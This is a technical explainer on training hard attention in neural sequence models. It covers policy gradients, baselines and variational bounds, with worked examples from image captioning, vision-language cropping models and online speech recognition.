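# Hard attention in neural sequence models: how networks are trained to select their input

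## What hard attention is and why backpropagation cannot train it

Attention lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. In soft attention, the common form, the network blends all the parts in varying proportions. In hard attention, it selects one part, or a fixed few, and ignores the rest at that step. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced soft attention, and *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) presented soft and hard versions of an image-captioning system. Soft attention became the core of large language models. Hard attention remained a specialized tool, mostly because it is difficult to train. Backpropagation, the ordinary way of training a neural network, does not show how to adjust the part that makes the selection.

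### Sequence models and their training

A sequence model turns one series of items into another, such as words in one language into words in another, slices of recorded sound into letters, or regions of a picture into a caption. In text models, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One half of the network, the encoder, turns each input item into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The other half, the decoder, uses these vectors, h₁, h₂, … hₙ, to write the output one symbol at a time, computing at each step a probability for every symbol that could come next.

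Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, until it gives high probability to the correct outputs in a set of examples. The usual measure is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. Its negative is the loss, which training lowers. A correct word with probability 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.05 gives a loss of 3.00. Training requires the gradient, which is the set of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. Each derivative measures how much the loss changes per tiny change in that parameter. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

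Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one backward pass through the network. It uses the chain rule, by which the derivative of a chain of operations is the product of the derivatives of the individual operations. If any one of those derivatives is zero, the whole product is zero.

### Soft and hard attention side by side

Before each output symbol, a small part of the network, the selector, compares the decoder's current state with every input vector and gives each one a score, eᵢ. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

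aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The two kinds of attention compute them in the same way but use them differently to produce c, the vector that the decoder receives at that step.

| | Soft attention | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Vector that the decoder reads | c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ | c = hₛ, for a single position s |
| Meaning of the weights | proportions in a blend | probabilities of selection |
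| Effect of a tiny change in one score | c changes slightly | c almost always stays the same |

Some hard-attention systems draw the position s at random according to the weights, and others take the position with the highest weight. The model's alignment is the record of which input position it selected for each output symbol.

Besides ease of training, Bahdanau and colleagues gave another argument for blending, though the design of their encoder weakens it. Their system translated "the man" into "l'homme". A strict word-by-word alignment pairs "the" with "l'", but the French article could be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun that follows. A blend can draw on both English words. However, their encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so each vector summarises the whole sentence with an emphasis on nearby words. The vector for "the" therefore already carries some information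 about "man", and a model that selected it alone might still get the article right. This also makes it harder to treat an alignment as an explanation of the translation.

### Why the selector gets no gradient

In an example with three input tokens, the selector's scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which softmax turns into selection probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only token 2 helps predict the next word. The decoder gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 if it reads token 2 and 0.05 if it reads either of the others. The selector is most likely to pick token 1, so training should raise the score of token 2.

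Under soft attention, training could at least make a start. Raise the second score by 0.01, and the weights move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.6986, 0.2016 and 0.0998. The blend shifts by a small amount, so the decoder's output shifts too, and the ratio of the change in loss to the change in score is a usable derivative. (The example does not fix what that derivative would be, since it gives the decoder's probabilities only for single tokens and not for mixtures of them.)

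If the model instead takes the highest-scoring token, it selects token 1 and the loss is 3.00. Raising the second score by 0.01 leaves token 1 with the highest score, so the decoder reads the same vector and the loss does not change. The derivative of the loss with respect to the second score is therefore zero, and the same is true for the other two scores. The selection changes only when the second score has risen by about 1.25 and overtakes the first, and the loss then jumps from 3.00 to 0.11. At the exact point of the tie, the derivative does not exist. Because the gradient at the current scores is zero, it does not show that raising the second score far enough would reduce the loss.

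*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem to a single score s and a choice between 0 and 1. The best choice is 1 if s is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the choice changes only when s crosses zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is the derivative of the loss with respect to the selected vector, multiplied by the derivative of the selected vector with respect to the scores. The second factor is zero except where the choice jumps, so the product is zero too.

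Drawing the token at random does not help. A model can draw a token by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and selecting token 1 if the number is below 0.7, token 2 if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and token 3 otherwise. If the number is 0.35, the model selects token 1. Raising the second token's score by 0.01 moves the first boundary from 0.7 to 0.6986, so the model still selects token 1. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) describes the derivative as zero almost everywhere when the model takes the maximum and as undefined when it samples. In either case, backpropagation gives the selector no usable gradient.

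The rest of the network still learns. Gradients flow as usual into the decoder, and into the encoder through the selected vector. Only the parameters that affect the output solely through the scores are not updated. In the example, the decoder would gradually get better at predicting from token 1 while the selector kept choosing token 1. This is arguably worse than no learning at all, because it hides the mistake.

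Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, say that the field moved from hard-threshold units to smooth ones because of this same flatness. They also point out that flatness does not always prevent training. Rectifier units output zero for any negative input, so their derivative is zero over half their range, but they still train well because a unit that is off for one example is usually on for another. This does not help with a hard selection, which is flat for every example.

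Sharpening soft attention until it behaves like hard attention does not solve the problem, because the gradient fades in the process. Softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero, but *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that multiplying the scores by a large enough factor makes the smaller weights round to zero in a computer's limited precision, which turns the blend into a selection. When the three scores are multiplied by ten, token 1 has a weight of 0.999996, and the second weight responds more than four thousand times less to a change in its original score than before.

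### Too many alignments, and one result at a time

The problem is easy to solve for a single choice among three tokens. Run the model once for each token and average the losses of 3.00, 0.11 and 3.00, weighted by the selection probabilities. The average is 2.42, and unlike the loss of any single run, it changes smoothly with the scores. For example, moving 0.1 of probability from token 1 to token 2 lowers it to 2.13. A training program could compute the derivative of this average exactly.

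The number of runs grows quickly because every output symbol needs its own selection, and the numbers of choices multiply. Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018), in *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, count the possible alignments as the input length raised to the power of the output length. With 20 inputs and 10 outputs, that is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. A machine that evaluated a million alignments a second would need nearly four months for one pass over one training example. This problem is separate from flat derivatives and would remain even if every step in the network were smooth, as long as each selection could affect the ones after it.

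A training program cannot run every alignment, so it has to learn from a few, and each run shows only how useful the selected tokens were. Suppose the program draws one token per attempt in the three-token example. Seven times in ten it draws token 1, and the correct word gets a probability of 0.05. That low probability could mean either that token 1 is a bad choice or that the word is hard to predict. The program has to draw token 2 to find out that it is better, and it draws token 2 only once in five attempts on average. Soft attention avoids this problem because every token enters every blend, so one backward sweep yields a derivative for each of the three scores.

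Useful selections are rarest at the start of training. A selector with random parameters spreads its choices more or less evenly, so with 20 input tokens it may pick a useful one only once in 20 draws. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (2023) finds that training with hard attention is particularly slow at this stage. Bengio and colleagues worried about a similar problem in units that random noise only occasionally switches on. A unit that is almost always off has few chances to be corrected, so it may stay off for a very long time.

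### Why researchers want it anyway

One motive for hard attention is to reduce computation. In *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks*, Cho, Courville and Bengio (2015) name two purposes of attention, to reduce the work of processing a large input and to improve the output by focusing on what matters. They concede that soft attention serves only the second, because it processes everything. In *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments*, Raffel, Luong and colleagues (2017) describe the computation as quadratic, so a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs require a million scores. Selecting one vector does not avoid this work by itself because, as Wang (2016) points out in *Survey on the attention based RNN model and its applications*, the encoder in the plain form of hard attention described above still has to process every item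 before the model can pick one, and the selector still scores them all. Hard attention reduces the computation only if the model can find its selection without scoring everything.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) describes language models in which each attention unit turns every token into a key made only of plus and minus ones. The unit reads the most recent earlier token whose key matches exactly, or nothing if there is none. Finding that token takes one lookup in a dictionary, which can be kept in main memory, and the speed of generating text stays constant as the text grows, until the dictionary is nearly full. The models, which have up to 834 million parameters, predict text only as well as soft-attention models with slightly more than half as many parameters. Training still takes quadratic time, so the speedup applies only once the model is in use.

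Another reason to use hard attention is to produce output while the input is still arriving. A system that blends the entire input for every output symbol cannot write anything until the input has ended, so it cannot caption speech as someone talks. *Monotonic Chunkwise Attention* (2017) describes an alternative that Raffel and colleagues proposed, in which the model moves through the input from left to right, decides at each position whether to stop there, and resumes from that place for the next output symbol. To select position j, it needs only the first j items of the input.

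Peng, Thomson and Smith (2018), in *Backpropagating through Structured Argmax using a SPIGOT*, argue that hard decisions inside a network are easier to inspect than probabilities spread over many options, which helps people find errors. A list of selected tokens is easier to read than a table of weights, but it may not be a faithful record of the information the model used. If each vector summarises the whole sentence, as in the encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues, a model that selects one word's vector may also be using information from the other words. The alignment shows only which vector the decoder read.

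### Four ways out

Researchers have worked around the zero gradient in four ways. The first, the policy gradient, samples selections at random and makes those that lead to good outputs more likely. It is general but noisy. The second, imitation, trains the selector to copy the choices of an expert procedure, so it requires someone to supply one. The third, exact marginalisation, sums over every possible selection, which is feasible when the model's structure lets that sum be broken into small ones. The fourth, relaxation, trains the model with a smooth approximation and switches to hard selection afterwards, so the model may behave differently in use than it did in training.

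## Image captioning: sampling one image region per word with policy gradients

Xu and colleagues used a policy gradient to train the hard-attention version of their image-captioning system, which selects one region of a photograph for each word it writes. Later systems for video games and translation adopted this approach.

### One region out of 196

The encoder is VGG, a 19-layer network from Oxford pretrained to label photographs. Xu and colleagues kept its parameters fixed and trained only the decoder and the selector. VGG turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, which gives the selector 196 regions to choose from. The decoder is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one word to the next. Before each word, the system draws one region according to the selector's probabilities. The decoder then uses that region's vector, its state and the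 previous word to compute a probability for each of the 10,000 words in its vocabulary.

A ten-word caption has 196¹⁰ possible alignments, or about 8 × 10²², so the training program has to sample.

### A lower bound that sampling can estimate

Let y be the correct caption and s one complete alignment, with a region for every word. The network gives the alignment a probability p(s) and, if it follows that alignment, gives the caption a probability p(y|s). The probability of the caption is the average over all alignments:

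p(y) = Σ p(s) p(y|s)

Training should raise log p(y). The difficulty is that the sum is inside the logarithm, and the logarithm of an average over a few sampled alignments is not, on average, the logarithm of the full sum. Xu and colleagues therefore train on a different quantity, L, with the logarithm moved inside the sum:

L = Σ p(s) log p(y|s) ≤ log Σ p(s) p(y|s) = log p(y)

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). L is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and raising L raises the lowest value the log-likelihood can take.

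In the example with three tokens, where only token 2 helps, the correct word's total probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, so the true log-likelihood is −1.51. The bound is −2.42, the negative of the average loss in that example. The two are equal only if the selector puts all its probability on one token or if every token gives the correct word the same probability.

A bad selection lowers the bound more than it lowers the log-likelihood. If tokens 1 and 3 gave the correct word a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the log-likelihood would fall only from −1.51 to −1.71, but the bound would fall from −2.42 to −7.39. Training on the bound therefore favours a selector that commits to one region over one that spreads its choices. Exact marginalisation, where feasible, avoids this by training on the log-likelihood itself.

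Both factors in L depend on the network's parameters. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to those parameters, the product rule gives

∇L = Σ [ p(s) ∇log p(y|s) + log p(y|s) ∇p(s) ]

The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p(s) = ∇p(s) / p(s), so p(s) ∇log p(s) can replace ∇p(s):

∇L = Σ p(s) [ ∇log p(y|s) + log p(y|s) ∇log p(s) ]

After this substitution, p(s) multiplies the whole bracket, so the gradient is an average over alignments, each weighted by its probability. The training program can estimate it by drawing a few alignments from the selector and averaging the bracket over them. Because the selector draws each alignment with probability p(s), the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for the gradient of the bound but not for that of the true log-likelihood.

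The term ∇log p(y|s) trains the decoder by ordinary backpropagation, with the selections held fixed. The term log p(y|s) ∇log p(s) trains the selector. It uses the derivative of the log-probability that the selector assigned to its own choice, and this log-probability is smooth because it comes from a softmax. It doesn't need the derivative of the selected vector, which made the gradient zero under plain backpropagation. The factor log p(y|s) acts as a reward because it is higher for alignments that make the correct caption more likely. Williams published this learning rule in 1992 as REINFORCE.

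### The forerunner

A year before the captioning system, *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) used the same rule to train a network that classifies images from small patches, or glimpses. After each glimpse, the network picks the coordinates of the next one. The reward is 1 if the final classification is correct and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient trains only the part that picks locations, and backpropagation trains the rest.

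On small images of handwritten digits, six glimpses of 8 by 8 pixels gave an error of 1.29%, against 1.35% for a simple network that read the whole image. The advantage was larger when Mnih and colleagues placed a digit on a canvas of 100 by 100 pixels containing fragments of other digits. Eight glimpses then gave an error of 10.83%, against 16.51% for a convolutional network, the standard type for images. The glimpse network's computation also stays the same however large the image is. The captioning system lacks this saving because its encoder processes the whole photograph first.

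Mnih and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tried a fixed list of locations and that learning became difficult with more than 25, whereas Xu and colleagues used 196.

### How noisy the estimate is

In the three-token example, the derivative of the log-probability of the drawn token with respect to token 2's score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the program draws token 2, and −0.2 if it draws another. Multiplying each derivative by its reward and averaging over the draws gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.11) + 0.8 × (−0.2) × (−3.00) = 0.46. The gradient is positive, so training raises the score of token 2, which has the higher reward.

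In a caption, however, the reward is the total log-probability of all the words. Suppose the caption has ten more words with a loss of 2 each, which add −20 to the reward. The reward is then −20.11 with token 2 and −23.00 with any other token. The average gradient is still 0.46, but the individual samples are now very far from it. The table shows the samples with and without a baseline, which here is the mean reward, −22.42, subtracted from every reward.

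| | Sample if token 2 is drawn (1 in 5) | Sample if another is drawn (4 in 5) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | −16.1 | +4.6 | 0.46 | 8.3 |
| Mean reward subtracted | +1.85 | +0.12 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

With the raw reward, drawing the useful token, token 2, pushes its score sharply down. The estimate is correct on average only because the program draws the other tokens four times as often, and each of those draws pushes token 2's score up a little. With the baseline, drawing any token pushes token 2's score up.

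Subtracting a baseline b does not bias the estimate, because it changes the mean by b × (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2), which is zero. The same is true for any selector, since its probabilities sum to one and so their changes cancel. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the selection.

The error of an average over n samples is the standard deviation of one sample divided by the square root of n. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient takes about 320 samples with the raw reward and two or three with the baseline. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient takes about 32,000 samples with the raw reward and 225 with the baseline. The baseline takes almost no computation and reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 140.

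In real captions, the contribution from the rest of the sentence is not constant, because it depends on other random selections. If that contribution had a standard deviation of 2, the samples would have a standard deviation of 1.06 even after subtracting the mean, and the program would need about five samples instead of two or three. In the rule that Xu and colleagues use, every selection also gets credit for the whole caption, including earlier words that it could not have affected.

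### Three stabilisers, and what one of them concedes

Xu and colleagues added three measures to make training more stable, one of which is a baseline equal to a moving average of past rewards. After each batch of 64 captions, the baseline becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new reward. The same baseline is used for every photograph, so it fits some badly. In the example, if a caption's reward is 5 below the usual level because the photograph is hard to describe, the standard deviation rises from 0.69 to 1.3. Mnih and colleagues instead trained their network to predict the reward from its current state.

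*Show, Attend and Tell* added an entropy term, which rewards the selector for spreading probability over many regions and keeps it from settling on one too early.

The last measure is to replace the sampled region, with probability one half for each photograph, with the weighted average of all 196 vectors. That average is soft attention, so the hard-attention model trained as a soft-attention model about half the time, which suggests that sampling alone did not train it reliably enough. Xu and colleagues write that the entropy term and the averaging both made learning more robust, but they give no scores for a model without them, so we can't tell how much of the final result came from the policy gradient.

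Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) relied on soft attention even more in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*. They trained agents to play five Atari games, selecting from 49 screen regions. Their hard-attention agent used the same average half the time, and it also had a warm start, using the image-processing weights of a trained soft-attention agent. The entropy term did not help. The soft agent still scored higher in four of the five games. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface regularly for air, the hard agent never learned to surface. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of policy gradients to get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

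### Scores on three sets of photographs

Xu and colleagues compared the system's captions with human-written captions of the same photographs, using two standard measures on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU-4 measures what share of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the system's caption also occur in the human captions, and combines the four shares into one number. It usually includes a penalty for captions that are too short, which Xu and colleagues left out. METEOR also accepts word stems and synonyms as matches, and gives more weight to how much of the human caption the system's caption covers.

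| Photographs | BLEU-4, hard | BLEU-4, soft | METEOR, hard | METEOR, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k (8,000) | 21.3 | 19.5 | 20.30 | 18.93 |
| Flickr30k (30,000) | 19.9 | 19.1 | 18.46 | 18.49 |
| COCO (82,783) | 25.0 | 24.3 | 23.04 | 23.90 |

Hard attention was clearly better than soft attention only on the smallest dataset. On COCO, it scored 0.7 points higher on BLEU-4 and 0.86 lower on METEOR. These are single scores without a margin of error, and Xu and colleagues used BLEU to decide when to stop training, which may favour that measure. The models also differed in more than their attention, because the soft version had a penalty that encouraged it to cover the whole picture over the course of a caption and a gate that could reduce the image input. An older model without attention matched soft attention's BLEU-4 score of 24.3 on COCO but scored almost four points lower on METEOR.

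Sampling one region per word, with all the techniques used to stabilise training, seems to have produced captions about as good as those from a weighted average of all 196 regions.

### Did the maps show what the model saw?

For each word, the system can produce a map marking the region it selected, and Xu and colleagues presented these maps as showing what the model "sees". They used example pictures they had chosen themselves to conclude that the alignments match human intuition very strongly and that the maps help explain mistakes, such as a caption that puts a clock in a woman's hand.

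Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, pointed out that nobody had measured how accurate the attention maps were, and did so for the soft-attention version. They used Flickr30k photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects named in each caption. On average, 0.38 of the attention weight for a phrase fell inside its box, compared with 0.32 for a map that spread its weight evenly over the photograph. When the model wrote its own captions, and they counted only phrases that also appeared in a human caption, the figures were 0.52 and 0.40. The maps were better than chance, but well short of a strong match with human judgment. Training the attention directly on the boxes raised the 0.38 to 0.43. They did not test the hard version.

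Some of the agreement may come from the encoder rather than the attention. *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (2019) tracked people's eyes while they described photographs and found that over 70% of the regions they looked at matched activity inside a VGG network, with no captioning model involved. The test was generous because it compared each region with the best match among 512 activity maps.

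Even a map that agreed perfectly with human judgment would not show that the model had used only the marked region. Xu and colleagues note that the encoder's regions overlap heavily. Because of the encoder's layers, each region's vector depends on a window 252 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph, although the pixels near the window's centre matter most. They also set the decoder's initial state from the average of all 196 vectors, so the decoder has information about the whole picture before it selects a region. The network of Mnih and colleagues comes closer to using only what it selects, since it receives no pixels outside its glimpses. However, the outer part of a glimpse can cover much of the image at low resolution.

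In *An empirical study on the effectiveness of images*, Delbrouck and Dupont (2017) used the method of Xu and colleagues to translate English captions into German with the photograph as a second input. Hard attention scored 38.01 BLEU-4 and soft attention 37.10. Their model had a gate that controls how much of the image reaches the decoder. With hard attention, the gate was nearly closed for a large number of sentences, so the model ignored the photograph. It still selected a region for every word, so a map of those regions would not have shown that the photograph was being ignored. The hard-attention model also beat a text-only model, which scored 34.11, but because the gate was so often nearly closed, some of that advantage probably did not come from the regions it selected.

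### What became of the method

The noise remained the main obstacle. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) tried to reduce it with better baselines and an inference network, a second network that helps propose selections during training. Harvey, Teng and Wood, in *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019), write that the high variance had made it hard to go beyond simple problems such as recognising digits. When they trained a network like that of Mnih and colleagues on photographs of faces, it learned a fixed first glimpse and then scattered the others almost evenly over the image. It learned faster when they gave it good glimpse sequences to copy for some of the training images. *Saccader* (2019) reached good accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a fraction of each image, but it was still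 less accurate than the best networks that process the whole image. Its classifier receives only the selected patches, so a person can see what it worked from, but the part that selects them receives the whole image, and the reasons for its choices remain hard to interpret.

The method returned in 2025 in vision-language models, language models that also accept images. These models shrink any image larger than a set size. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, calculate that a detail 50 pixels wide in a 45-megapixel photograph shrinks to about 15 pixels at a cap of 3.8 megapixels. To recover such detail, a model that can crop writes the coordinates of a box as text, and a program cuts that box out of the original photograph, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input. Backpropagation cannot pass through the cutting, so the policy gradient is again the natural tool. This is only partly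 hard attention, since the shrunken photograph stays in the input and the model blends it with the crops by soft attention.

### DeepEyes: learning where to crop

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained an open model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, to crop up to six times before it answers a question. They gave it no examples of good crops. Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws several complete answers to the same question and computes for each one

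A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The gradient multiplies each answer's advantage A by ∇log p of everything the model wrote, including the coordinates. This is REINFORCE with a baseline fitted to each question, unlike the moving average that Xu and colleagues used. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, A is +1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 256 questions per step for 80 steps, about 330,000 answers in all.

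Early in their experiments, the model still made few useful selections because it rarely cropped, and when it did, it often chose the wrong place. To work around this, they removed questions that the untrained model always or never answered correctly, and among the questions about fine visual detail kept only those that it could answer when given the right region. They also added a bonus for cropping, given only if the final answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on V* and HR-Bench, two tests about small objects in large images.

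| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no cropping | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Cropping allowed, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Cropping allowed, bonus if correct (DeepEyes) | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

The model soon stopped cropping without the bonus. DeepEyes gained 18.9 points on V* when trained with the bonus, but the same training without any crops gained 17.3. Cropping made a big difference only on the largest images, in HR-Bench 8K, where the gap was almost 12 points.

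Later work casts doubt on even that. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) repeated the training with the released code and tested the model with and without the crop tool. The model scored 69.9 with crops and 68.9 without them on HR-Bench 8K, and on HR-Bench 4K it did two points better without them. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of two Qwen models on six tests, with and without the tool, at 21 points during training. They attribute over 70% of the change in accuracy to improvement that also appears without the tool. Training mostly taught the models to avoid mistakes that the tool had caused, and did little to help with questions they could not already answer without it.

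### What a crop tells a person

A crop is easier to check than an attention map, since anyone can see whether it contains the answer. Ma and colleagues checked the crops for 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong after cropping. The crop was in the wrong place in 52 cases, the object was still too hard to make out in 10, and the crop contained enough to answer the question in the other 37. The crops were better where cropping had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Human reviewers and an AI model agreed that the crop made sense in 63% of those cases for Qwen2.5-VL, and in 93% for Qwen3-VL, which had learned to crop before this training began.

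*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that the crops DeepEyes makes are extremely small and often contain too little information. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) altered the crops that models received and found that, in many cases, the crop had no causal effect on the answer. A correct answer after a well-placed crop is therefore weak evidence that the model used the crop.

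For example, Lin and colleagues edited a photograph of a woman holding up a smartphone so that she held a TV remote instead. DeepEyes cropped the whole remote, then wrote that the zoomed-in image confirmed a smartphone. Given only the crop in a new conversation, it correctly answered that the object was a TV remote. The model had selected the right region and could recognize the object in it, but it answered based on what people usually hold up in that pose. A reward for correct answers cannot correct this habit on the original photograph, because guessing and reading the crop earn the same reward there.

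Their remedy is a contrast set, which asks the same question about several versions of a photograph that differ only in one small object. A model solves the set only if it answers correctly for every version. With three versions, a model whose answer does not depend on the object can solve at most one set in 27 on average, or 3.7%. DeepEyes solved 2.9% of the sets when the images and crops were capped at one megapixel, and 9.7% at its maximum resolution.

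Lin and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on such sets. Their method, CrossRPO, compares each answer only with other answers to the same version, and increases the reward when the model also gets the other versions right. At the maximum resolution, CrossRPO raised the share of solved sets from 34.6% to 63.3%, while ordinary GRPO on the same data reached 59.3%. However, GRPO did better at the two lowest resolutions, and at four of five resolutions on photographs in which the researchers had swapped real objects instead of editing the image. Most of the improvement seems to come from the contrast sets themselves, which contain photographs where the obvious guess is wrong.

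*ZoomLynx* (2026) relies less on reward. Its training data include the model's own failed crops, each followed by a teacher's correction, so the model learns partly by imitating these corrections.

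## Speech recognition: learning when to output a symbol

A model that transcribes speech live cannot use soft attention over the whole recording. The attention weights must sum to one, so the model cannot compute any of them until it has scored the last slice of sound, after the speaker has finished.

Luo, Jaitly and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Online Alignments with Continuous Rewards Policy Gradient*, got around this by turning the choice of input into a choice of when to output. Their network reads the slices of sound in order and decides at each one whether to output a symbol or wait for more sound.

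### One decision per time step

Each slice of audio covers 30 milliseconds. At every step, a recurrent network receives the new slice, its previous decision and the previous symbol of the transcript, and updates its internal state. From that state it computes a probability of outputting a symbol, then decides at random, with that probability, whether to output one. If it does, it also assigns a probability to every possible symbol, and the training program compares these with the next symbol of the correct transcript. Otherwise, the step adds nothing to the loss.

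The alignment is the list of steps at which the network outputs a symbol. With 100 steps and 10 symbols, there are about 17 trillion possible alignments, so the training program samples them. As in the captioning system, a policy gradient trains the decisions and backpropagation trains the rest of the network. The baseline depends on the input and on the symbols output so far, and each decision gets credit only for what comes after it.

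In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) had already trained a network to make more such decisions per step. Their model resembles a Turing machine, the theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step it moves its reading position on the input back, forward or not at all, does the same with its position in a memory, and decides whether to output a symbol, which gives 18 combinations. It learned to copy and reverse strings with policy gradients, but only when training began with very short strings and gradually lengthened them. It learned a task either within 20,000 updates or not at all, and it never learned to add long numbers. Luo and colleagues attribute the better practical results of their own model to its single random decision per step.

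### Silence and clustering

The reward is a sum of log-probabilities, which are never above zero, so a network that never outputs anything gets the highest possible reward, zero. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues adopted a rule from Zaremba and Sutskever. Once the number of remaining steps falls to the number of symbols still missing, the training program forces the network to output a symbol at every step. The rule depends on the length of the correct transcript, so it can only apply during training.

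The network can still output symbols at bad times. It output them all in a cluster, either at the very start of the recording, when it had processed almost no audio, or at the very end, when its state had to store the whole utterance. It had great difficulty recovering from this, which Luo and colleagues attributed to gradients that were too noisy and biased.

Luo and colleagues addressed this with an entropy penalty, which makes confident decisions less rewarding. At each step, the reward increases by −λ log p, where p is the probability the network gave the decision it drew and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, the average bonus is 0.69 per step when the network gives output and waiting equal probability, and 0.06 when it gives one of them a probability of 0.99. A network that waits with near certainty for most of the recording, then outputs everything at once with near certainty, gets almost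 none of this bonus. Luo and colleagues also tried penalising departures from a target rate of output, which helped less.

A good alignment is also confident, so the penalty must eventually weaken. Luo and colleagues started its weight, λ, at about 1 and shrank it slowly on the smaller of their two datasets, and kept it at 1 for the first 200,000 updates on the larger one. They call the penalty crucial, although a similar term had not helped the Atari agents of Sorokin and colleagues.

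Even so, the network needed more than 100,000 updates before it learned anything meaningful, after which progress was steady. Dropout, which switches off random units to prevent memorisation, stopped the network from learning at all when Luo and colleagues used it from the start. Joining three 10-millisecond frames into each slice helped because it left fewer decisions to learn.

### Phonemes and newspaper sentences

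Luo and colleagues first tested their hard-attention model on TIMIT, a collection with 3,696 short training recordings labelled with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The phoneme error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes divided by the number in the correct transcript. The model's error rate was 21.5% with ordinary recurrent layers and 20.5% with a more elaborate type. Their own soft-attention model had 24.5%. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), an older method that sums over alignments instead of sampling them, had 19.6%.

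The second test, on sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, was harder. The network was trained on 81 hours of speech to output letters, and its error rate was 27.0%, compared with 18.6% for a soft-attention model and 27.3% for a CTC model. (Luo and colleagues label these as phoneme error rates, but Raffel and colleagues list the 27.0% as a word error rate, which fits a task of writing text.) The comparison with soft attention is not quite fair, because that model's encoder read the recording in both directions and could use later parts of it. Luo and colleagues also say that their network was small. Many of its mistakes sounded like the correct words, such as "new merce" for "numerous".

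The timing of an output does not show when the word was spoken. In one example that Luo and colleagues plotted, the speech stopped about halfway through the recording, but the network output the last words only at the very end. They suggest that it did not need to clear its memory while no new sound was coming in. The timing also does not show which sound the network used, because the recurrent state carries information from all the sound so far. It does guarantee that no symbol depended on sound that came after it was output, which soft attention over a whole recording cannot.

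### A second network that sees the transcript

The policy gradient wastes many of its samples on useless selections. In *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference*, Lawson, Chiu and colleagues (2017) drew better samples by using the correct transcript, which is available during training. They kept the model of Luo and colleagues, except that the network stays on the same slice of sound after outputting a symbol, so it can output several symbols there.

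They also added an inference network, which is used only during training. At each step, it uses the whole recording, read in both directions, along with the current correct symbol and the previous decision, to give a probability of output. The training program draws alignments from this network instead of from the selector. Knowing the correct symbol makes it easier to decide when to output it. Showing the inference network symbols far ahead did not improve results further.

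Samples from the inference network come from the wrong distribution, so each needs a corrective weight. Let q(s) be the probability that the inference network gives to alignment s. The weight is

w(s) = p(s) p(y|s) / q(s)

Averaged over draws from q, this weight equals p(y), the probability of the correct output, because multiplying by q(s) cancels the denominator. Taking the logarithm before averaging gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as in the captioning system:

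Σ q(s) log w(s) ≤ log p(y)

If q equals the selector's own distribution, the weight reduces to p(y|s) and the bound is the one that Xu and colleagues used. Other choices of q can give a higher bound. The bound is highest when q is the probability of each alignment given the correct answer. In the three-token example, these probabilities are 0.16, 0.82 and 0.02, compared with the selector's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Every weight is then 0.22, and the bound equals the true log-likelihood.

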